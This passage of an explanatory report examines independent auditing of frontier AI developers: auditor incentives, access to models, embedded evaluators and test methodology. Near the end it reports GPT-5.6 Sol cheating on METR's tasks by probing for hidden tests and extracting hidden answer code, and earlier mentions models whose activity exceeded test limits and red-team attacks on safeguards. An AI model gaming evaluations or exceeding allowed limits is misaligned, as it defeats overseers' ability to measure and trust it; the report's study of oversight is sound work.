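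Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Stein and colleagues also favour a mix of public money and industry fees. If contributions were voluntary, the largest contributor could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. If evaluating six developers cost $60 million a year, the government could charge each $10 million, or charge in proportion to the computing power each used for training, so that the smallest would pay less.

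A shared fund does little if Tarn still chooses the auditor, because Tarn can reward a lenient one by choosing it again. Taking away that choice matters more than changing who pays the auditor. The California panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, according to CalMatters.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both selection and payment comes from Gujarat. Its High Court has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

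By 2009 the Board, the plants and the auditors all thought the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800, but plants paid an average of 24,000 and could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. During 2009 and 2010 the new system worked as follows:

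- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the experiment didn't test a levy on the plants.
- **Re-checking.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
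- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
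|---|---|---|
| Excess of reported over measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the colleges found that 56 percent of readings met the legal limit, but the auditors reported that about 85 percent did. So auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 percent.

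The readings for airborne particles show how auditors cheated. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings in the old system were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit (labeled "just under the limit" in the table), where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were.

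Some firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so a stricter test of competence would not have solved the problem.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

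The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The Board rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it ordered or threatened one of these penalties in over 70 percent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

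The evidence that the new system made reporting more honest is stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants in the new system submitted no audit, so even a well-designed audit system needs someone to enforce the requirement to be audited.

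The researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though something else might have changed that year. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't assigned.

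Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees, paid by the plants, across the state in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the study, reports that by 2019 the Board had not introduced on-site re-checks and officials only read through the audit reports. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the version Gujarat adopted works.

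### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

A fixed fee would be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy, but it has to be high enough to pay for thorough testing. The researchers there used the Board's standard charges for pollution samples. No comparable price list exists for attacking an AI model, so a regulator might have to pay for auditors' time at a set rate. If the fee covered only two days of testing, auditors would be tempted to cut corners, as Gujarat's were.

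Random assignment would need more changes. Any of Gujarat's certified firms could measure the same pollutants, but perhaps only two accredited evaluators could test Tarn's model for biological misuse, and one might have a conflict of interest. A regulator would have to draw from a separate list for each specialism. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. Osier could work at Tarn for three years, for example, with neither side able to end or extend the arrangement.

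Tarn might also cooperate less with an auditor it didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they get an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. That drawback is probably worth accepting if Tarn would otherwise hire a more agreeable auditor.

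Re-checking is the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. The engineering colleges repeated a standard measurement at the same pipe or chimney. Stein and colleagues estimated that having experts attack a single advanced model could soon take 10 to 100 people a month if the risks proved serious, so repeating one evaluation in five would be expensive. A second team might also get a different result because it was more skilled, or because Tarn had changed the model in between.

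A regulator could still re-check some things cheaply. Osier could record its tests, and another firm could rerun a sample of them on a saved copy of the same model. This would catch invented results, the main problem in Gujarat, but it wouldn't reveal that Osier had chosen easy tests. A second team would occasionally have to evaluate the model from scratch to find that out. The regulator would then have to investigate any large difference between the teams' results, since the difference alone wouldn't prove that either had cheated.

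Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky without a reliable measure of the truth. If both teams missed the same dangerous ability, they would earn the bonus for agreeing. Regulators would also find it harder to spot cheating from statistics alone than they do with industrial plants. A cluster of readings just under the limit is obvious across hundreds of plants, but six developers would produce too few reports for such a pattern to appear.

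### What an honest report costs an auditor

An auditor can have a strong financial incentive to please a client. Suppose Tarn is worth $2 million a year in profit to Osier, and Osier expects to keep it as a client indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that future income is worth $2 million ÷ 0.10, or $20 million today. If an adverse report has a 50 percent chance of losing Osier the client, an honest adverse report costs it $10 million on average.

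Suppose the law imposes a $30 million penalty for a false report. If officials detect a false report with probability *p*, the expected penalty is $30 million × *p*, which exceeds $10 million only if *p* is greater than 1/3. If officials catch only one false report in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to exceed $10 million.

A fifteen-person firm probably couldn't pay that. If Osier owned only $5 million, fining the firm more than that would add nothing, and the fine wouldn't outweigh the $10 million even if detection were certain. The threat of losing its licence might deter it more. If its other clients were worth $40 million in total, the threat of losing them would deter a false report when the chance of detection was above one in four, even without a fine. An auditor with only one or two clients would have much less to lose.

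Limiting how long an auditor can serve a client also helps. If Osier could work for Tarn for only three more years, the business would be worth about $5 million, honesty would cost Osier $2.5 million, and a $30 million penalty would deter lying if the chance of detection was above one in twelve. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but the law didn't include it. Rotation isn't enough by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but an auditor known to be lenient could move on to another plant.

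Assigning auditors at random more directly reduces their incentive to hide problems. If an adverse report doesn't affect an auditor's future work, the auditor loses nothing by writing one. Even a small expected penalty would then be enough to deter a dishonest report, unless the developer offered a bribe.

A ban on fees that depend on the result leaves most of this temptation in place. Illinois's audit law and California's SB 813 both have such a ban, and Tarn could obey it by paying Osier $2 million this year whatever the result. The $10 million that Osier could lose by reporting honestly comes from contracts that Tarn might not offer in later years. The ban prevents a client from paying only for a pass, but the client can still replace an honest auditor.

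### Pressure without fees

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems, which goes further than a ban on result-dependent fees would require. It depends on donations instead, and it can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. His testimony is convincing because it casts doubt on METR's own independence, which is against his employer's interest, but it doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

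The pressure persists because METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, and it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR has no fee to lose, but a harsh report could still lead a developer to withdraw the access its work depends on. Refusing fees also makes hiring harder. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, and it has to do so without their money.

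Other evaluators appear to have the same worry. The legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't name them, but her account matches what Saurous said in public.

An organisation is less exposed to pressure from developers if it has other work to do. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood Research doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be unpleasant but wouldn't threaten its existence. Redwood can risk offending a developer partly because it can do much of its research without a developer's cooperation. An evaluator that specialises in testing unreleased models can't do that work without developers' permission unless the law requires them to give it access.

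## Giving the auditor access to models, records and staff

Even an auditor that doesn't fear losing a client learns only what the developer lets it see. In Illinois, auditors will have a right to relevant documents but no express right to run the model or question staff. Most other access to frontier developers depends on contracts, so developers can negotiate what they show, to whom and for how long.

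### What an auditor may need

| Access | Question it helps to answer | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: sending requests and reading the answers | What does the model do when a customer asks? | The developer may see the test questions and train later models on them. |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the filters? | Anyone who stole the login could get dangerous help. |
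| Internal reasoning: the notes a model writes before it answers | Did the model plan something that its answer hides? | Competitors could train their own models on the notes. |
| Weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? | A thief could run the model without any safeguards. |
| Training records | Did training reward bad behaviour or include the test questions? | They hold valuable trade secrets and sometimes personal data. |
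| Internal test results | Did the company leave out bad results? | They show attackers where the safeguards are weak. |
| Incident logs | What has already gone wrong? | They may contain customers' data. |
| Interviews | Do staff do what the documents say? | An employee may reveal a secret or suffer for being frank. |

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, reports that its new model can't break into a protected network. If a filter blocks every request from Osier, the imaginary evaluator, Osier learns about the filter but nothing about the model. With the filter off, Osier might see the model fail to break in. Tarn's internal results might then show that an earlier version had succeeded, and Tarn's staff might explain in an interview what changed.

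Testing a model without its safeguards can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some hacking tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. Two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended limits.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. An evaluator who can only send requests learns only how the model responds to the requests they think to try. If a model misbehaves once in a million requests, an evaluator who sends 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about a hundred cases in that time. With access to the weights, the evaluator can calculate which wording is most likely to defeat the safeguards, or train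 the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the developer built and tested the model, so they can trace a problem to its cause.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more reserved. It says outside assessments complement a company's own work "where appropriate" and describes developers choosing the time and depth most likely to produce useful results.

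The Forum's own description of this work supports fairly deep access. Repeating a test may take a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and it often reveals mistakes in the original. The Forum also concedes that documents show how a company designed a safeguard, which may differ from how it works in use. But it warns that full replication is costly and may be impossible without exposing trade secrets. That is a fair reason to control access carefully, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide when access is appropriate, because the developer has the most to lose from a bad result.

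### The four assurance levels

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose connect what an auditor sees to what it can claim.

At level 1, "limited assurance", the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It can query several versions, read their reasoning and switch off the filters, but it sees few internal documents. It must disclose conflicts of interest and meets lighter independence rules than at higher levels. After three weeks, Osier could report that it had found no evidence that Tarn's model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. It could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and it would take Tarn's word for most other things.

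Level 2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers are using the model it examined. The auditor needs accreditation, income from more than one source, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. At this level, Osier could say that it had reproduced Tarn's results and that Tarn had followed its own rule for approving a release. Osier would probably catch carelessness or selective reporting, but not a model that Tarn had trained in secret.

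At level 3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for years. It has full access to every model, including the weights and training data, and can examine any decision and read internal messages about safety. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, unless the company had tampered with the monitoring.

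Level 4, "very high assurance", is for parties that expect each other to cheat, as the United States and China might if they agreed on limits to AI. Several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. A government would probably have to take part. The auditors could tell whether a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to evade them, though a completely new method of evasion might still work.

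Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The scheme is based on reasoning about what each kind of access can reveal, because too few deep audits of AI companies have been done to show how many problems each level would catch.

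### Protecting secrets without silencing the auditor

Companies in other industries show outsiders sensitive material under tight controls. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may examine a competitor's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar controls for AI audits. Auditors could work at the developer's offices, use monitored company computers and divide the most sensitive material among themselves so that few people see all of it. Confidentiality agreements would make auditors liable for leaks.

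Secure hardware could eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Each precaution can also weaken the audit. If Osier runs its tests on Tarn's computers, Tarn may see the questions and prepare its next model for them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe. A limit on copying can stop Osier from keeping the evidence for its conclusion. Vetting can keep out a spy or a persistent critic. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the teams now assessing it, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

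Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two more precautions that companies and evaluators discussed in the autumn of 2026. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators, which would make frank interviews difficult. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks between competitors but make scarce experts less available.

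Confidentiality terms can stop an auditor from publishing its findings. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. Suppose Osier, an auditor, tests a filter made by Tarn, a developer, and finds that it lets through 40 of 100 requests for attack code. If the contract treats that result as confidential, Tarn can say it had an outside evaluation while preventing Osier from publishing the result.

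A better contract lets the auditor disclose that something is missing and how much it matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

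If Tarn refuses all access, Osier could give its best estimate of the risk or assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris points out that the best estimate rewards a company for hiding unusually bad practices, while assuming the worst lets the company dismiss the assessor as ignorant. He says the second problem arose when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible. Brundage and colleagues favour drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses without good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor could avoid some of the difficulty by publishing its risk estimate separately from a grade for cooperation.

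### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examine internal records for METR's work on what happened. Mother Jones reports that the team initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and was invited back twice, for a total of six days.

The team's three members had six days on site, far too little time to read everything. The team acknowledged in its report that it had "to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability it considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

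The investigation was still useful, because the public would otherwise have had only OpenAI's account. But investigators who arrive after an incident depend on what the company happened to record, and they have to spend part of the visit learning how its systems work. They also need insiders to tell them where to look. The team's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher the company later dismissed.

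### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An evaluator embedded in a company could already know its systems and staff when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow and said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

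OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious in negotiations. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though a source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

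Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on 15 October, come fairly close to Amodei's proposal. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question those redactions. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

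Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and, as a first-tier evaluator, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

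Accenture is a poor choice if the aim is independence. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The minimum conditions in the evaluators' open letter would rule out such a relationship. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its assessments.

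METR's position at Anthropic meets many of the conditions for level 2 and a few for level 3, but METR is excluded from too much to have the "full access" that level 3 requires. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. The important difference is that Anthropic volunteered, whereas banks must accept examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes or describes their terms at length.

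| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | One training run in the first phase |
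| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, the technical access can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, though OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey.

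The assessors have much less freedom to look around than an employee. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may prevent an accidental leak, but managers also learn which employees wanted to talk.

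Apollo can't publish information from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI told its critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to work more closely with them over time. Four short projects may be a sensible start, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise. As thezvi notes, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the central task of a compliance audit.

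### The dismissals at OpenAI

There was already a dispute over what OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely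 with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes another company statement that an investigation had confirmed the violations, and reports OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

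The public statements don't establish which account is right. An employee can have a legitimate role in helping an auditor and still have a duty not to share certain files. Either way, a Tarn employee who had read about the case might refuse in an interview to tell Osier anything that wasn't already in a document. Written rules on what staff may share would help, as would private interviews, which METR proposed in October. A company could still break such rules, so employees would also need legal protection against retaliation.

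### Researchers who test without an invitation

Researchers can also test a public model without the developer's permission, but trying to defeat the model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical controls on copyrighted works.

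A developer can reduce this risk with a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against research that follows certain rules. OpenAI promised in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* to treat good-faith security research as authorised under anti-hacking law, not to bring copyright claims for bypassing controls, and to waive any terms of service that would interfere with the work. Researchers had to test only the listed systems, avoid other people's data and report any flaw promptly.

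They also had to keep the details secret until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Secrecy makes sense for a flaw that would expose customers' passwords, but the same rule would let the developer decide when the public saw evidence that a model helps people make weapons. The policy covers "vulnerability research", which clearly includes finding a broken login page but may not include showing that a model gives dangerous answers.

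A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments as well as developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would cover only people who follow established best practices, and it shouldn't leave a gap in liability. If a researcher's careless test of Tarn's model damaged a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation.

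## Testing the model and interpreting the results

Once an evaluator has access to a model, it has to decide what to test and how much the results prove. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shortly before its release in September 2026. The testing took place over ten business days through an API, the connection that software uses to send requests to a model. Ten days is short even for level 1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

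### From a risk claim to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a claim that the results could support or contradict. METR examined the claims that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies or whether the model had particular "alignment properties" (how far a model acts as its developers intend), so the result isn't a general verdict on Opus 5.5.

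"Dramatically" can be interpreted in many ways. Osier, the imaginary evaluator, could test the narrower claim that the model made by Tarn, the imaginary developer, can't help a person with one year of security training shut down a hospital's computers. Osier would then write a threat scenario describing the attacker's skills, money and time, and the steps of the attack. The attacker has to get into the network, take control of more machines, avoid detection and lock the records.

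Osier should focus on the steps that stop most attackers today, because help with an easy step adds little danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar "bottleneck assessment" for biological weapons, in which outsiders check that the test covers the abilities experts consider necessary. It also warns that a quiz about pathogens may only measure knowledge of general microbiology, and hacking exercises may only measure skill at puzzles.

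METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about concepts, using arguments that people had rated. The first can be scored by timing the training run, but scoring the second depends on human judgement. Researchers need both abilities, since they also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

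### Elicitation and comparison with people

The evaluator next tries to bring out the model's full ability. It connects the model to a harness, software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and decides how many attempts to allow. If Tarn's model breaks into a test network in 10 percent of independent attempts, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

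The right number of attempts depends on the scenario. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again with little effort, but someone making a toxin may not know that a batch has failed. Osier should also check whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If doubling the number of attempts from ten to twenty raised the score, forty might raise it further, and the score at twenty is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

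Evaluators also test versions with weaker safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes one in which a variant with reduced safety training had to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

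METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares a model with people, not just with other models, by timing people on the same tasks. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours, it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model might finish in minutes.

For misuse, comparing people who have the model with people who don't is more useful. Suppose Osier gives 50 novices Tarn's model and another 50 only a search engine. In the first group, 20 complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, compared with 10 in the second. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the model might barely help or might nearly triple the success rate.

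Asking people how much a model helps them is cheaper and much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

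### Attacking the safeguards

Tests of the safeguards should use the version of the model that customers will get. The testers act as attackers. They reword requests, look for cases where the safety rules conflict, or start with innocent questions and make each one slightly worse than the last.

Results can differ greatly by subject, and a single average score would not show these differences. In tests with multi-turn conversations, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

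Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards). That result depends on how hard skilled people tried. If Osier attacks Tarn's filter for 400 hours and 50,000 members of the public later attack it for an hour each, the public will have spent 125 times as long. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

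Osier should also count how many legitimate requests the filter blocks. Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it worked on reducing false alarms in its cyber safeguards. A filter that annoys paying customers is likely to change soon, and test results for the old filter may not apply to the new one.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose Osier sends 300 requests for attack code and Tarn's filter blocks them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

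*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 300 trials, *p* is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, so lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials.

| Independent trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If Tarn receives 50,000 such requests a month, a failure rate of 1 percent would let 500 through, and a rate of 0.1 percent would still let 50 through.

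These bounds are too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Osier might have written only 30 requests and sent each one ten times. If the filter nearly always treats a repeated request the same way, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30, and the upper bound is close to 10 percent.

The bounds also apply only to the kind of request that Osier chose. An attacker looks for a wording that works and shares it, and that wording might succeed every time even if the filter stopped everything Osier tried. Osier's results can also overstate how often the filter fails in real use. In the earlier example, 40 of Osier's 100 disguised requests got past Tarn's filter, but the rate for customers' dangerous requests may be lower, since most people may not disguise theirs. Estimating the rate in real use would take a random sample of real requests.

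### The developer's comments and the final report

The developer usually sees a draft before publication. This review can improve the evaluation, because Tarn's engineers might notice that a broken tool in Osier's harness made the model fail. Tarn could also use the review to soften the findings.

METR drafted the summary of its work on Opus 5.5 that appeared in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic reviewed and edited the summary, and METR approved the final text. On the main result, Anthropic said the external testing was consistent with its own conclusions, which were that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers and that internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of development on a sustained basis.

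METR was also working on its longer assessment of Anthropic at the time, from 12 August to 29 October. In November it published that estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

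The two results leave very different impressions, but they don't contradict each other. The later assessment covered unreleased models and training data and included interviews with staff, while the capability tests covered one finished model. METR couldn't have learned from ten days with Opus 5.5 how well the model's unreleased successors were doing.

Readers can judge the effect of a developer's comments if they can see what changed. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions and an appendix on the differences. A test report should also give the exact model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, since any of these can change the result.

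### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much scoring rules can matter (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its harness, and written answers to questions about risk.

METR ran the model, Sol, on its standard set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code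 that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

By METR's usual method, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Sol would have been far ahead if its cheating had counted as success. Discarding those attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for evaluating a strong model, which is why the interval became so wide. 11,400 hours is more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

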